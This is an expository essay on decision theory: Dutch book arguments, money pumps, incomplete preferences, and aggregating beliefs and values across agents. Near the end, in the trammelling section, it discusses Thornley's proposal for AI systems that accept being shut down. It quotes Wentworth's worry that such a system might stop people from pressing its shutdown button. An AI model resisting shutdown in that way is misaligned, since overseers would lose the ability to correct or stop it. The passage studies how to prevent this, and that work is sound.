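Easwaran and Stern, who quote this reply, largely agree with it. They argue that a group's credences are under rational pressure to cohere when its members share something they value and can coordinate their actions. In the car park, Christensen and his wife can disagree about the weather, since nothing they care about depends on it. Inside the shop, they ought to talk, because if she buys strawberries and cheese for a picnic while he buys a joint of meat to roast by the fire, they will have paid for two dinners and will eat only one.

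Another of their examples separates the two conditions. Two politicians from one party have credences of 2/3 and 1/3 that the stock market will rise. The optimist ties the party's fortunes to the market so that the party gains one point in the polls if the market rises and loses two if it falls. The pessimist arranges for it to gain one point if the market falls and lose two if it rises. Each man's gamble is fair by his own credence, but together they lose the party a point whatever the market does. They should have coordinated. If one of them were instead a wealthy donor legally barred from discussing strategy with the party, the party would still lose the point, but neither man would be irrational. Nor would anyone blame the optimist for failing to agree with an opponent who wants the party to do badly.

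A person's earlier and later selves usually meet both conditions better than two different people do. They care about much the same things, and the earlier self can inform and direct the later one through memory and intention. So a person has more reason to keep her credences in line with her later ones than with her neighbour's, but this doesn't make Conditionalization a universal law. Easwaran and Stern think that someone who undergoes a religious conversion may reasonably treat his earlier self as a competitor. A person who drank heavily last night may have been irrational to drink, but Easwaran and Stern don't think it obvious that she is irrational to have lost track of what she knew. The flying drug seems to be a similar case, because the sober Tom can't reason with the drugged one.

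Easwaran and Stern argue that a group can't protect itself by coordinating its bets while leaving its members' beliefs alone. People who plan together don't yet know which choices each of them will face, so they have to agree on the ratio of possible gain to possible loss that makes a risk worth taking, and a credence supplies this ratio. The argument is convincing about the prices at which members act, but it doesn't show that their beliefs must agree. A household could quote 55 cents for every rain ticket while Ruth and Tom still disagreed in private.

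Tom on Tuesday also shares money with both Tom on Monday and Ruth. Moving closer to Ruth's opinion may take him further from the credence he planned on Monday. Easwaran and Stern suggest that a group that can't be perfectly coherent should be as coherent as it can, but they leave open how someone should choose between two groups he belongs to.

### Which failures of Reflection a trader can exploit

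In *Reflection, Introspection, and Book*, Zollman and Dorst (2024) ask when a trader can profit from someone who violates Reflection. They use an averaged form of the principle, in which today's credence should equal the average of the credences one might have tomorrow, weighted by their probabilities.

The example is a fair coin toss. If the coin lands heads, the agent will see this and become certain of it. If it lands tails, she will learn nothing and keep her credence of 0.5 in heads. Her possible later credences in heads average 0.75, but her present credence is 0.5, so she violates Reflection.

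This state is odd because someone who knew all this and noticed that she was still unsure could conclude that the coin had landed tails. Zollman and Dorst describe two agents, here called Una and Nora, who don't draw that conclusion. Una's opinions are unstable. Tomorrow she will know that she is unsure, but she will no longer believe that heads would have convinced her. Nora lacks introspection, meaning certainty about her own credences. She will still believe that heads would have convinced her, but she won't be able to tell whether she is convinced.

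Suppose first that the agent must post prices equal to her credences. Today, the trader pays her 50 cents for a ticket that pays $1 on heads. If she posts a price of $1 for heads tomorrow, the coin has landed heads, so he makes no further trades and collects $1 on his ticket. If she posts 50 cents, the coin has landed tails, and he sells her two worthless heads tickets at 50 cents each. She loses 50 cents overall either way.

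Una has no defence against the trader, but Nora can find one. When Nora sees that she is about to post 50 cents, she learns that her credence is 0.5 and can infer tails. If she makes that inference, she stops violating Reflection as soon as she acts. Otherwise, the trader can still exploit her.

Making the trader propose the prices doesn't change much. He can offer her a single heads ticket at 99 cents as a test, and if she refuses it, he knows the coin landed tails and can sell her many heads tickets at 50 cents. But Nora can learn the same thing from her own refusal.

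The result changes if the trader must fix all his offers today and can't adapt them to what she does. Una still loses. The trader offers her two bets:

| | Heads, and she is certain | Heads, and she is unsure | Tails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today's bet | −$1 | −$100 | +$2 |
| Tomorrow's bet | $0 | +$7 | −$3 |
| Total | −$1 | −$93 | −$1 |

Today Una gives the middle column a probability of zero, so today's bet looks good to her. If she is unsure tomorrow, she will think the middle column is as likely as tails, so tomorrow's bet will look good too. No fixed set of offers can do this to Nora.

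Whether Nora is at fault therefore depends on which trader is the right test. Zollman and Dorst leave this open, but they point out that all three versions assume the agent reliably acts on her credences and knows that she does. She can then infer what she believes from her choices, so a failure of introspection can't last long. If her choices were noisier, as they would be if her brain estimated probabilities by drawing random samples, the failure might persist and might even be rational. Nobody has yet settled what would count as a Dutch book against such an agent.

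They also show that obeying Reflection can be the worse policy. Nora could satisfy it by ignoring the coin and keeping her credence at 0.5 even when it lands heads. But by her present credences, leaving a decision to a self who ignored the coin would never be better, and for some decisions it would be worse.

Mahtani's stricter test requires a set of bets to lose money under every interpretation of the words in it. The Dutch book argument for Reflection fails this test, and whether the one for Conditionalization passes is an open question. The argument for Reflection fails because van Fraassen's trader relies on a ticket about Ruth's own credence. If "credence" meant something else, that ticket could pay her $10 on a morning when the trader had no reason to buy anything back.

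### Learning from a wrong model

An agent can revise its beliefs by the correct rule and still misunderstand its evidence. Suppose Ruth has a barometer that falls before 60% of rainy days and 40% of dry ones, and rises before the rest. She thinks it falls before 90% of rainy days and 10% of dry ones. Her credence in rain is 0.5 before she looks. By Bayes' rule, it becomes 0.9 if the barometer falls and 0.1 if the barometer rises.

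When the barometer falls, the trader sells her a $1 ticket on rain for 80 cents. When it rises, he sells her a $1 ticket on dry weather for 80 cents. She thinks each ticket is worth 90 cents. Before a rainy day, she has a 60% chance of gaining 20 cents and a 40% chance of losing 80, which is an expected loss of 20 cents. The odds are the same before a dry day, so she loses an average of 20 cents a day whatever the weather, even though she wins on most days.

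Catonini and Lanzani, in *A Dutch-book trap for misspecification*, prove two theorems about agents in Ruth's position. First, updating by Bayes' rule is necessary and sufficient to prevent a trader from guaranteeing the agent a loss on every possible course of events, even if the agent is wrong about how strongly the evidence bears on the claim. This protection fails if the agent still thinks a state is possible after evidence that rules it out. Second, to avoid an expected loss in every state, the agent must also use the correct probabilities for the evidence and start from a lexicographic prior, a ranked list of probability functions. The agent turns to the next function on the list when something happens that the earlier ones treated as impossible.

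A simple case shows why the correct probabilities help. Suppose Ruth understands her barometer and accepts only bets that she expects to profit from. Her average expected gain across rainy and dry days, weighted by her prior, equals the average of what she expects to gain after each reading. She expects a gain after either reading, so the bets can't have an expected loss on both rainy and dry days. This is true for any prior that rules out neither kind of weather.

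Catonini and Lanzani apply their result to correlation neglect, the mistake of treating related pieces of evidence as independent. Someone who reads the same rumour in two newspapers and counts it twice may update perfectly by Bayes' rule and still face an expected loss. The trader doesn't need to know the true probabilities exactly if his own error is small enough compared with the agent's.

An agent with an expected loss may still come out ahead on a single bet. The loss becomes nearly certain for a large population of agents, or for one agent who faces the same choice repeatedly. Catonini and Lanzani suggest that populations whose members don't share their experiences are especially vulnerable, since different members can then hold different mistaken beliefs. To avoid the loss, Ruth needs a better model of her barometer. Showing her both offers in advance wouldn't help, because by her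 own figures accepting both gains her an average of 10 cents a day in either weather.

### Seeing the loss coming

Tom knows his own habits as well as the trader does. Patrick Maher and Isaac Levi both argued that he wouldn't buy the tickets in the evening, because he would foresee selling the rain ticket at a loss.

Skyrms replies that the trader has no reason to leave if Tom buys nothing. If Tom then wakes to a west wind, the trader can still offer him 50 cents for a rain ticket, and Tom will still think the offer fair. By his evening credences, that ticket is worth 60 cents. In the evening, he therefore expects to lose 10 cents if the wind is from the west, or 5 cents on average across both cases. Buying the tickets would lose him 5 cents for certain, so he expects to do no better by refusing them.

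The trader can then make Tom prefer to accept by adding a cent to every offer he takes. If Tom buys now, he loses 2 cents in a west wind and 3 cents otherwise, but if he refuses, his expected loss is 4.5 cents. He therefore chooses the sure loss knowingly. Skyrms writes, "'Seeing it coming' does not help." The trader isn't bluffing either, because if he began with the same credences as Tom and conditionalized, he would value the ticket at 60 cents in the morning and gladly buy it for 50.

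Rabinowicz constructs a similar trap for preferences. The academic with the circular preferences could avoid exploitation by her dean if a single refusal ended the negotiations. She would foresee that a second change of contract would lead to a third, which would return her to the full professorship $60 poorer. So she would change only once, paying $20 for the assistant professorship, which she prefers to the full professorship.

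Now suppose that the dean holds three meetings and, if she refuses an offer, repeats it at the next meeting. At the last meeting she will accept whatever he offers, because she will prefer it to the contract she has. Working backwards, she sees that refusing once would leave her with the associate professorship after paying $40, while accepting every time would leave her with the full professorship after paying $60. She prefers the second outcome, so she accepts all three offers and ends up $60 poorer with the full professorship she started with.

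The academic has to reason backwards from the last meeting and assume that she would choose rationally even after a foolish move. Many decision theorists think that assumption is too strong. Tom's trap doesn't require it, because the extra cents make the evening tickets worth buying whatever he does in the morning.

Foresight can also make an agent miss a gain. Suppose the dean reverses the cycle and pays her $20 for every change to a contract she likes less, but stops at the first refusal. Three changes would bring her back to her original contract with an extra $60. If she reasons back from the last offer, she refuses the first because she expects to refuse the others too.

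### Deciding on everything at once

Frederic Schick objected in 1986 that a package of trades needn't be worth the sum of its parts. Tom may think each of the three trades fair and still refuse them as a package. Skyrms had suggested some years earlier that anyone who valued the same bets differently as a package must be logically confused. Rabinowicz sides with Schick, pointing out that a knife is more useful than a fork, but a knife and fork together are more useful than two knives.

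This fits Rabinowicz's thesis that competent agents who mind losing are exploitable only when they decide piecemeal. The thesis also allows for someone who sells a ticket on a logical truth for 90 cents. She loses on a single trade, so deciding piecemeal isn't the cause, but either she isn't competent, because she failed to recognize a logical truth, or she doesn't mind losing. Ruth's barometer case falls outside the thesis because she loses only in expectation.

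In 1990, Edward McClennen proposed resolute choice as a way to treat offers that arrive on different days as a single decision. A resolute agent plans for the whole sequence and follows the plan, even if at some later point she might be expected to prefer something else. She remains free to deviate but doesn't. Tom would resolve in the evening to refuse every offer, including the morning offer that will look fair to him.

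On Rabinowicz's reading, McClennen thinks a later self, such as Tom in the morning, has reason to follow a plan made the night before because the plan is a reasonable compromise that can benefit all the selves who carry it out. The earlier self can't bind the later one just by making the plan. This compromise is close to the promise that would have got Ruth and Tom their pepperoni pizza, and it has the same weakness, since it works only if the parts can keep an agreement.

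Levi took almost the opposite view to Rabinowicz. He accepted the Dutch book argument when all the bets are offered at a single time, because someone who takes them all could have refused them all and done better in every possible case. When the bets come at different times, Tom has no such option. In the evening he can refuse the evening's tickets, but he can only predict what he will do in the morning. Levi saw no irrationality in this, since Tom never chooses an option worse than another open to him. In Levi's terms, the trader merely taxes Tom for his habit. Levi thought that changing one's preferences or beliefs to avoid a tax was a case of sour grapes.

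Rabinowicz responds by changing the example. Suppose Tom could decide on the whole sequence of bets in the evening and would stick to his decision but, like most people, decides on each offer as it comes. He then has the option of refusing every bet, just as someone offered simultaneous bets does. Levi answered that it is irrational to ignore any option one has. If Levi were right, the arguments from simultaneous bets would also fail, because the agent's mistake would be choosing bets one at a time rather than having those credences.

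That demand seems too strong, as Rabinowicz says, because no one considers every option they have. Someone deciding whether to buy bread could always consider buying bread and then whistling. He proposes a weaker requirement that anyone who considers an option should also consider at least one alternative that is better in every case, if one is available. Tom meets this requirement because he never considers "accept all three", so he needn't consider "refuse all three".

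Rabinowicz therefore reverses Levi's ranking. An agent who decides separately about bets that are offered together has to ignore the other offers. In an example from Adam Elga, an agent's credence in heads is a range from 0.2 to 0.8, and it judges every gamble by the least favourable credence in that range. It can buy a heads ticket and a tails ticket for $10 each, and the winning ticket pays $25. By the agent's rule, either ticket alone has an expected loss of $5, but the two together guarantee a gain of $5. As Sahlin and Weirich pointed out, foresight is enough to secure that gain if the tickets are offered one after the other. The agent knows that once it holds the heads ticket it will want the tails ticket too, so it buys both. If the tickets are offered together and it considers each in isolation, it buys neither and misses the $5.

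Over days and years, however, agents normally make decisions one at a time. Rabinowicz therefore thinks the arguments about changing beliefs give the stronger practical reasons, even though the rules they support seem less compelling in themselves.

Levi's objection is strongest when an agent already has a bad habit of revising its beliefs and can't change it, and weaker when the agent or its designer can still choose how it will revise them. Skyrms also models this choice, using a trader who starts with the same credences as the agent and conditionalizes. The agent expects to lose to this trader unless it chooses Conditionalization, in which case its expected loss is zero.

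Even so, Skyrms agrees with Maher that agents shouldn't do whatever it takes to avoid such losses. Ulysses expected that the Sirens' song would convince him it was safe to sail towards them. He could have made his earlier credences match his later ones by deciding beforehand that, if he heard the song, the rocks would be safe, but he had his crew tie him to the mast instead.

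## Choice problems: parts that outvote or veto one another

Parts that agree on every fact can still lose money together if they want different things. Suppose Ruth, Tom and their daughter Meg have booked a week in the Alps. They know what each possible trip would be like but rank the trips differently.

| | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | Alps | Beach | City |
| Tom | Beach | City | Alps |
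| Meg | City | Alps | Beach |

Ruth, Tom and Meg choose their family trip by majority vote, and they have booked the Alps. Their travel agent charges $20 for each change of booking, which each of them thinks is worth paying for a better trip. He offers the city instead of the Alps, and Tom and Meg outvote Ruth. He then offers the beach instead of the city, and Ruth and Tom outvote Meg. Finally, he offers the Alps instead of the beach, and Ruth and Meg outvote Tom. The family has paid $60 to return to its original booking, and the agent can repeat the same offers.

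None of the three would fall for this alone, because each ranks the trips from best to worst, but the majority's preferences run in a circle. Condorcet described such cycles in 1785. Suppose each person scores their favourite trip 2, the next 1 and the last 0. Switching from the Alps to the city costs Ruth 2 points, and she gains 1 by switching to the beach and another by returning to the Alps. Tom's and Meg's gains and losses also cancel, as anyone's must when the plan ends where it began, so the only net loss is the fees. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) uses the term "dynamic choice problem" for a series of choices that serves someone badly even though each choice seems to serve them well.

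Looking ahead doesn't protect the family from losing money. The dean's repeated offers trapped the academic only if she trusted herself to choose well even after a foolish move, but Gustafsson has a trap that doesn't require this trust. In the family's version, the travel agent announces all his offers beforehand and stops as soon as they accept one. They can first pay him $20 to keep the Alps. If they refuse, he will offer a free swap from the Alps to the beach. If they refuse that too, he will offer a free swap from the Alps to the city.

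Tom and Meg would vote for the city at the end. If the family refused the beach, it would therefore go to the city, so Ruth and Tom would vote for the beach. If the family refused to pay, it would therefore go to the beach, and Ruth and Meg would rather be in the Alps with $20 less. So the family pays $20 for the trip it had already booked. Accepting any offer ends the dealings, so nobody has to guess how the family would behave after a mistake. If small additions of money don't change the preferences, Gustafsson can lengthen the list of offers until the payment exceeds $1 million.

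Some families can use majority rule without losing money. If Meg shared Ruth's ranking, the two of them would win every vote and the travel agent would earn nothing.

### Giving every part a veto

The committee in *Why Subagents?* accepts a change only if it lowers no member's utility. Under this rule, Ruth blocks the swap from the Alps to the city, and she and Meg both block the swap to the beach. If the family had started with the beach or the city, at least one member would have blocked each swap from there too.

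The rule makes a money pump impossible. To pump the family, the travel agent would have to return it to its original trip with less money, which all three members like less than what they started with. The family accepts no trade that lowers any member's utility, so no series of accepted trades can lead to that outcome.

The drawback is that the family lacks a complete ranking of its holiday options. Even a free breakfast in the city wouldn't change Ruth's vote, so where the family goes on holiday depends on what it happened to book first.

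Wentworth also works backwards from a pattern of choices to a committee. His eater won't trade pepperoni for mushroom or mushroom for pepperoni. Suppose she also likes either topping better than plain cheese, and both together best. Each pizza can then be described by two numbers, one for pepperoni and one for mushroom. Plain cheese is (0, 0), the single toppings are (1, 0) and (0, 1), and both together are (1, 1). The eater accepts a swap exactly when neither number falls, so two committee members are enough to reproduce her choices. Mathematicians call the smallest number of members needed the order dimension of the preferences. It is finite if there are finitely many options, but may be infinite otherwise.

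A single scale can't represent the eater's preferences exactly. Scores of 0 for plain, 1 for pepperoni, 2 for mushroom and 3 for both would agree with every preference she has, but they would also imply that she prefers mushroom to pepperoni, and she won't trade pepperoni for mushroom.

The committee can also represent preferences that depend on the past. Wentworth imagines a traveller who prefers New York to Boston if he has come from Washington, and Boston to New York if he has come from Philadelphia. These preferences are consistent if we count "New York, from Washington" and "New York, from Philadelphia" as separate states. The traveller can't change where he came from, so he can never trade one of these states for the other and needs no preference between them.

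In a financial market, the distribution of wealth among traders is a hidden state of this kind. Two markets with identical prices may buy different portfolios because different people have the money. The traders won't spontaneously redistribute their wealth, so the market keeps whichever distribution it has. Wentworth concluded in 2019 that a market can be impossible to exploit and still have no utility function.

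### Waiving the vetoes

In 2019 Wentworth also thought that a committee with vetoes needn't waste anything. He withdrew this claim in *Why Not Subagents?* and credited Nate Soares, another AI researcher, with changing his mind.

Ruth and Tom's pizza order shows why. Their utilities are the same as before, but this time a coin toss decides whether they start with mushroom or anchovy, and the shop offers them one swap. If they have mushroom, they can swap it for anchovy, and if they have anchovy, for pepperoni.

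| Start | Result with vetoes | Ruth | Tom | Result without vetoes | Ruth | Tom |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mushroom | Mushroom | 1 | 2 | Anchovy | 3 | 1 |
| Anchovy | Anchovy | 3 | 1 | Pepperoni | 2 | 3 |
| Average | | 2 | 1.5 | | 2.5 | 2 |

With vetoes, Tom blocks the anchovy and Ruth blocks the pepperoni, so they keep whatever the coin gave them. If, before the toss, they sign a contract giving up both vetoes, each gains half a point on average. They eat anchovy half the time with or without the contract. In the other half, it replaces mushroom with pepperoni, which each of them likes one point better.

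Ruth and Tom have to sign the contract before the coin lands, because once the pizza is on the table, the contract would make Ruth lose a point if it is anchovy or Tom lose a point if it is mushroom.

A plain waiver also works less well if the shop makes both offers in turn. Ruth and Tom would then finish with pepperoni every time. Pepperoni is worth 2 to Ruth, the same as her average with the veto, so Tom would get the whole gain. Wentworth and Lorell solve this by putting a lottery in the contract. Tom gives up his veto for certain, but Ruth gives up hers only if a second coin, tossed when they sign, lands heads. On heads they finish with pepperoni and on tails with anchovy, which brings the averages back to 2.5 and 2.

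The general argument works the same way for any options A, B and C where the agent prefers B to A but doesn't rank either of them against C. Wentworth and Lorell call this pattern of preferences strong incompleteness. In the pizza case, A is mushroom, B is pepperoni and C is anchovy. The contract adds a preference for C over A with probability p and a preference for B over C with probability q. The agent ends up with C more often as p rises and less often as q rises.

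Suppose both probabilities are 1. If the agent gets C more often than before the contract, lowering p restores the old frequency. If it gets C less often, lowering q does. With the right probabilities, the agent gets C exactly as often as before, and the only change is that it sometimes gets B instead of A, which every part prefers.

While any strong incompleteness remains, the parts can gain by signing another contract. Once none remains, the agent can treat as tied any options it still doesn't rank, and numbering the places in the resulting order gives a utility function. This was impossible for the pizzas before the contract, because mushroom would have had to tie with anchovy, and anchovy with pepperoni. Mushroom would then tie with pepperoni, although Ruth and Tom both prefer pepperoni.

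Soares therefore claims that parts with separate aims have an incentive to become a single utility maximizer. Wentworth and Lorell apply this claim to markets, which most economists say can't usually be described by one utility function. They argue that if the economists are right, somebody could earn money by arranging the missing contracts and taking a share of the gains.

The numbers in this construction only put the options in order. They don't show that the agent would weigh risks as expected-utility theory requires.

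Wentworth and Lorell also admit several gaps. The parts in their model vote on each pizza without considering the next one, yet they sign a contract for the sake of future pizzas. This makes sense if a designer or natural selection shapes the parts beforehand. If the parts look ahead when they trade, they may want a pizza for what they can swap it for. Mushroom, for example, becomes valuable if vegetarians are offering sausage for it, then loses that value as closing time approaches. The contract would therefore have to specify a policy that changes with time and information. If the parts disagree about which offers are likely, there may be no lottery that both find attractive, though they might be able to bet with or insure each other instead.

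### Thornley's reply

The philosopher Elliott Thornley blames the loss on the veto rule. An agent that has no preference between two options is free to choose either, but the veto rule makes it keep the one it has.

Suppose Ines, who eats alone, has the preferences that Ruth and Tom have as a pair. She prefers pepperoni to mushroom but doesn't rank either against anchovy. She knows the shop will offer to swap her mushroom pizza for anchovy, and then the anchovy for pepperoni. She can accept both swaps without going against any of her preferences. She gets the pepperoni without a contract, and she still has no preference between pepperoni and anchovy.

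The same freedom could lose her something. Suppose she has a mushroom pizza with olives, and the shop offers to swap it for an anchovy pizza, then to swap that for a mushroom pizza without olives. She doesn't rank anchovy against either mushroom pizza, so she might accept both swaps and lose her olives for nothing. But her preferences don't force her to accept both. Thornley proposes that an agent like Ines should never choose an option it likes less than one it has already turned down. If Ines follows this rule and accepts the first swap, she keeps the anchovy pizza, because she likes the mushroom pizza without olives less than the one she gave up.

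Thornley argues that this policy never requires an agent to act against its preferences, provided that its strict preferences are transitive and it can foresee the offers and reason backwards from them. Suppose the agent prefers A to B and B to C, has turned down A, and now must choose between B and C. The policy would rule out B because it is worse than A, so the agent would have to take C despite preferring B. But by transitivity, C is also worse than A. The agent would have foreseen that turning down A could lead only to something worse, so it would have kept A.

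Thornley doubts that missing a gain counts against the agent's preferences if the agent can't see ahead. Someone who doesn't buy a winning lottery ticket also misses a gain, but she had no way of knowing the ticket would win. A short-sighted agent won't notice the pepperoni it could have had, so missing it gives the agent no reason to change.

This reply works better for Ines than for Ruth and Tom. Once Ines has the anchovy, no part of her opposes swapping it for pepperoni. Ruth does oppose that swap, because she loses a point, so the pair would still need her promise.

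Random offers also make things harder for Ines. Wentworth suspected that Thornley's counterexamples relied on the agent knowing in advance which trades would come, and the coin toss supports this. If Ines starts with mushroom and refuses anchovy, or starts with anchovy and refuses pepperoni, she has turned down nothing better than what she keeps. She can therefore follow Thornley's policy and still end up with mushroom half the time, when accepting both swaps would have given her pepperoni instead. To avoid this, she has to decide before the toss what she will do in each case, and then stick to it.

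The policy also requires Ines to remember what she has turned down, whereas an agent with complete preferences can choose by looking only at its current options. If her preferences are transitive, she can forget any rejected option that is worse than another rejected option, but the list may still grow. No policy of turning things down will protect an agent from an opponent who can take things without asking.

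### Petersen's theorem

In *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023), the economist Sami Petersen proves a more general version of Thornley's point. He calls an agent invulnerable if it never accepts a sure loss or passes up a sure gain that it could have foreseen. His agent chooses among plans that specify what to do in every situation that might arise.

Under the rule Petersen calls Dynamic Strong Maximality, the agent rejects, at each point, any plan that it likes less than another available plan, and then any plan that it considers exactly as good as a rejected one. It may follow any remaining plan, except one that it liked less, at an earlier point, than another plan available then. Before the offers begin, Ines can plan to keep the mushroom with olives or to finish with anchovy. She can't plan to finish with plain mushroom, and the rule still excludes that plan if she gets as far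 as the anchovy. In the coin toss, the rule excludes refusing both swaps, because before the coin lands that plan is worse than accepting both.

Petersen shows that an agent following this rule is invulnerable, even if its preferences are incomplete. The proof assumes that there are finitely many plans and that the agent has precise credences and fixed preferences. Those preferences needn't be transitive, but they can't contain a cycle in which any step is a strict preference. The theorem therefore doesn't cover the majority's preferences about holidays.

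The theorem needs another assumption if the agent picks its favourite plan at each point without asking whether it will carry it out. In that case, the chance of an event mustn't depend on what the agent plans to do afterwards. If the agent instead reasons backwards from its own predicted choices, the theorem holds without this restriction. Backward reasoning needs a way to handle ties, so Petersen has the agent consider each tied choice separately and then compare where they lead. He also shows that this isn't enough without the part of the rule about plans that were worse earlier. Petersen lists a paper on the subject, *Dynamic Choice without the Completeness Axiom*, as forthcoming in *Theory and Decision*.

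### Do the gaps in the preferences last?

Even if an agent with incomplete preferences can avoid losses, the rule it follows to do so might gradually make it act as if its preferences were complete, which Petersen calls trammelling. This matters for Thornley's proposals for AI systems that accept being shut down, because they rely on incomplete preferences. A system with no preference between an earlier and a later shutdown would have no reason to spend resources on causing or preventing shutdown.

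In a passage written with Eric Chen, Petersen argues that trammelling doesn't occur if the agent knows what choices are coming. He imagines a hungry and thirsty mule standing five metres from both a bale of hay and a bucket of water. Once it starts walking towards the hay, we can predict that it will end up there. But this doesn't show that it prefers hay, since it could just as well have set off for the water.

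Wentworth replied in the comments that he thought this only moved the trammelling to the start. As he understands the rule, the agent first picks a plan, then acts as if it had complete preferences that fit the plan. For the shutdown problem, he cares about what the system does, not whether it might have chosen a different plan. A system that had settled on keeping its shutdown button unpressed might stop people from pressing it.

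Petersen answered that complete preferences would give the wrong predictions. Suppose Ines can choose mushroom with olives, plain mushroom or anchovy. She will never choose plain mushroom, so we might describe her as indifferent between the other two. Now suppose anchovy with extra cheese, which she prefers to ordinary anchovy, replaces the plain mushroom. If she were indifferent, she would always choose the extra cheese, but she may still choose the mushroom with olives. Petersen also said that Thornley's proposal has further requirements for what the system does with the button. The two agreed that the question is whether such an agent's behaviour would show a lasting gap, but they didn't settle it.

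Unforeseen choices do cause some trammelling. Suppose Ines swaps her mushroom with olives for anchovy, expecting no further offers, and the shop then offers her plain mushroom. If she follows a rule against choosing anything worse than what she could have had, she must keep the anchovy, because she likes plain mushroom less than the mushroom with olives she gave up. In this one choice, she acts as if she preferred anchovy to plain mushroom, although she doesn't.

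Petersen proves that this effect is limited. If the unforeseen choices involve only options the agent already knew about, no trammelling occurs. Suppose instead that there are new options, and that they fall into families, such as mushroom pizzas and anchovy pizzas. The agent can compare any two options within a family but none from different families. Then its choice always stays open between at least as many options as there are families. Ines may have to reject plain mushroom, but she never has to decide between the best mushroom pizza and the best anchovy pizza.

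The proof doesn't cover chance events, and its assumption about families is strong. Ruth and Tom's full menu violates that assumption. They both like sausage best, so as a pair they can compare sausage with mushroom and with anchovy, but not mushroom with anchovy.

An agent can also choose badly because it didn't know a better option was coming. Complete preferences wouldn't help with that.

### Gustafsson's case for completeness

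Gustafsson thinks that rational preferences must be complete, and his argument challenges Thornley's policy for relying on memory. Once Ines has given up her olives, she can't get them back, so he regards them as a sunk cost. He thinks a choice should depend only on what the agent can still reach, a principle he calls Decision-Tree Separability. It implies that Ines would not be irrational to swap the anchovy for plain mushroom.

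But paying for something she could have kept for free is irrational, so Gustafsson places the mistake at the first swap. Trading the olives for anchovy could leave her with something worse than what she had but not with anything she prefers, so she should refuse the trade as a precaution.

This precaution protects Ines from losing her olives, but Gustafsson then builds a trap that exploits it. Suppose Ines has no preference between mushroom and anchovy, and a dollar or two wouldn't change that. She has a mushroom pizza, and the shop makes her these offers in order, stopping as soon as she accepts one.

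| Offer | What could follow if she refuses | What a cautious agent does |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the mushroom for $1 | Mushroom for $2, or free anchovy | Accepts |
| Keep the mushroom for $2 | Free anchovy | Either |
| Take the anchovy for free | Free mushroom, or anchovy for $1 | Accepts |
| Take the anchovy for $1 | Free mushroom | Either |

We can work out Ines's choices from the bottom of the table to the top. She might accept or refuse the last offer. If she refused the free anchovy, she might therefore end up paying $1 for it, and she couldn't end up with anything she prefers to having it for free, so she would accept it. When offered the mushroom for $2, she could then either pay or wait for the free anchovy. Refusing the first offer might therefore cost her $2 instead of $1, and couldn't lead to anything better. So she pays $1 for a pizza she could have kept for nothing.

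If Ines followed Thornley's policy, she could refuse the $1 offer and would then have to refuse the $2 offer too. She would finish with either the free anchovy or the free mushroom. The disagreement is therefore about whether an agent's later choices may depend on the options it has turned down. Gustafsson's principle is plausible if each choice must be justified without appeal to earlier ones. But remembering those options does Ines no harm here and never makes her choose something she likes less, so it is hard to see what she gains by ignoring them.

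Gustafsson's conclusion is also about what rationality requires, and he says it doesn't matter how likely an agent is to meet such a trap. His conclusion therefore doesn't imply that capable agents will have complete preferences. A machine that Thornley designed would keep its dollar even if Gustafsson were right to call it irrational.

Gustafsson says an agent can have complete preferences without ranking everything in advance, just as a calculator can add any two numbers without storing all the answers.

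Incomplete preferences also create a problem when choices involve risk. *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance* (2023) proves that if an agent's preferences are incomplete over a rich enough range of options, they can't satisfy both of two attractive principles, Independence and Negative Dominance. Under Independence, an agent who prefers X to Y must also prefer a given chance of X to the same chance of Y when the rest of the gamble is identical. Under Negative Dominance, an agent who prefers one gamble to another must prefer some possible result of the first to some possible result of the second.

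A committee with vetoes can break the second principle. Suppose Ruth and Tom can either have a dinner worth 1 point to each of them or toss a coin between two other dinners, one worth 3 to Ruth and 0 to Tom, the other worth 0 to Ruth and 3 to Tom. The toss is worth 1.5 points to each on average, so both vote for it. But whichever dinner results, the person who gets 0 would veto swapping the first dinner for it. The pair therefore prefers the gamble to the first dinner, but doesn't prefer either of the gamble's possible results to that dinner.

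This isn't a money pump, and someone might reasonably accept it as a drawback of treating two people's interests separately. But it counts against the idea that we can allow incomplete preferences and leave the rest of decision theory unchanged.

### Reasons to become more consistent

Katja Grace, who studies the future of AI, has asked whether an agent with inconsistent preferences has reason to become more consistent. Ines has only a weak reason, because good planning already protects her from sure losses and completing her preferences would mainly save her some memory. Ruth and Tom have a stronger reason before the coin toss, because a contract would give each of them half a point. Once the coin lands, one of them no longer has that reason.

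The family with the cyclic majority seems to have the strongest reason of all to change its preferences. Ruth, Tom and Meg would each rather have the Alps and $60 than the Alps alone, so all three want to end the cycle. They can do this by reversing any one of the majority's three preferences. Reversing the preference for the city over the Alps gives the ranking Alps, beach, city, which is Ruth's. Reversing the preference for the Alps over the beach gives Tom's ranking, and reversing the preference for the beach over the city gives Meg's.

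Each repair would send the family to a different place, so they would disagree about which to adopt. If they voted, Tom and Meg would prefer Meg's ranking to Ruth's, Ruth and Tom would prefer Tom's to Meg's, and Ruth and Meg would prefer Ruth's to Tom's.

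## Aggregation theorems: parts that differ in beliefs as well as aims

Ruth and Tom could both gain from the pizza contract because they agreed that the coin was fair. If Ruth had been almost sure they would start with anchovy, she would have expected to lose nearly a point by signing. Economists have studied when a group whose members disagree about the facts can still act as a single Bayesian, with one set of credences and one utility function.

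### When the parts share their beliefs

In 1955, the economist John Harsanyi proved a theorem about groups whose members share the same credences. If the members and the group all maximize expected utility, and the group goes along with any preference that all its members share, then the group's utility function is a weighted sum of theirs. For Ruth and Tom, leaving aside a constant,

household's utility = a × Ruth's utility + b × Tom's utility

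where neither a nor b is negative.

*Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) gives a geometric reason for the weights. Each plan the household could follow is a point on a graph, with Ruth's expected utility on one axis and Tom's on the other. The household can toss a coin between any two plans, so the points form a convex set. A plan is efficient if no other plan is a Pareto improvement on it, so efficient plans lie on the upper right edge of the set, where a straight line can touch the set without cutting through it. The slope of that line gives the weights.

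A weighted sum also gives the pair a preference between the dinner worth 1 point to each of them and the two dinners worth 3 to one person and 0 to the other. With weights of 1/2 each, the first dinner scores 1 and the other two score 1.5, so the pair prefers either of those to the first. The theorem doesn't determine what the weights should be. If Ruth's weight were 0.8, the pair would choose the dinner worth 3 to her, which would score 2.4.

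### Why one Bayesian can't represent two

Now suppose that Ruth's credence in rain tomorrow is 0.8 and Tom's is 0.3. The geometry still works if each axis uses that person's own credences. With equal weights, an efficient plan maximizes half of Ruth's expected utility plus half of Tom's. We can sort this sum by the weather:

- Rain: 0.40 × Ruth's utility + 0.15 × Tom's utility
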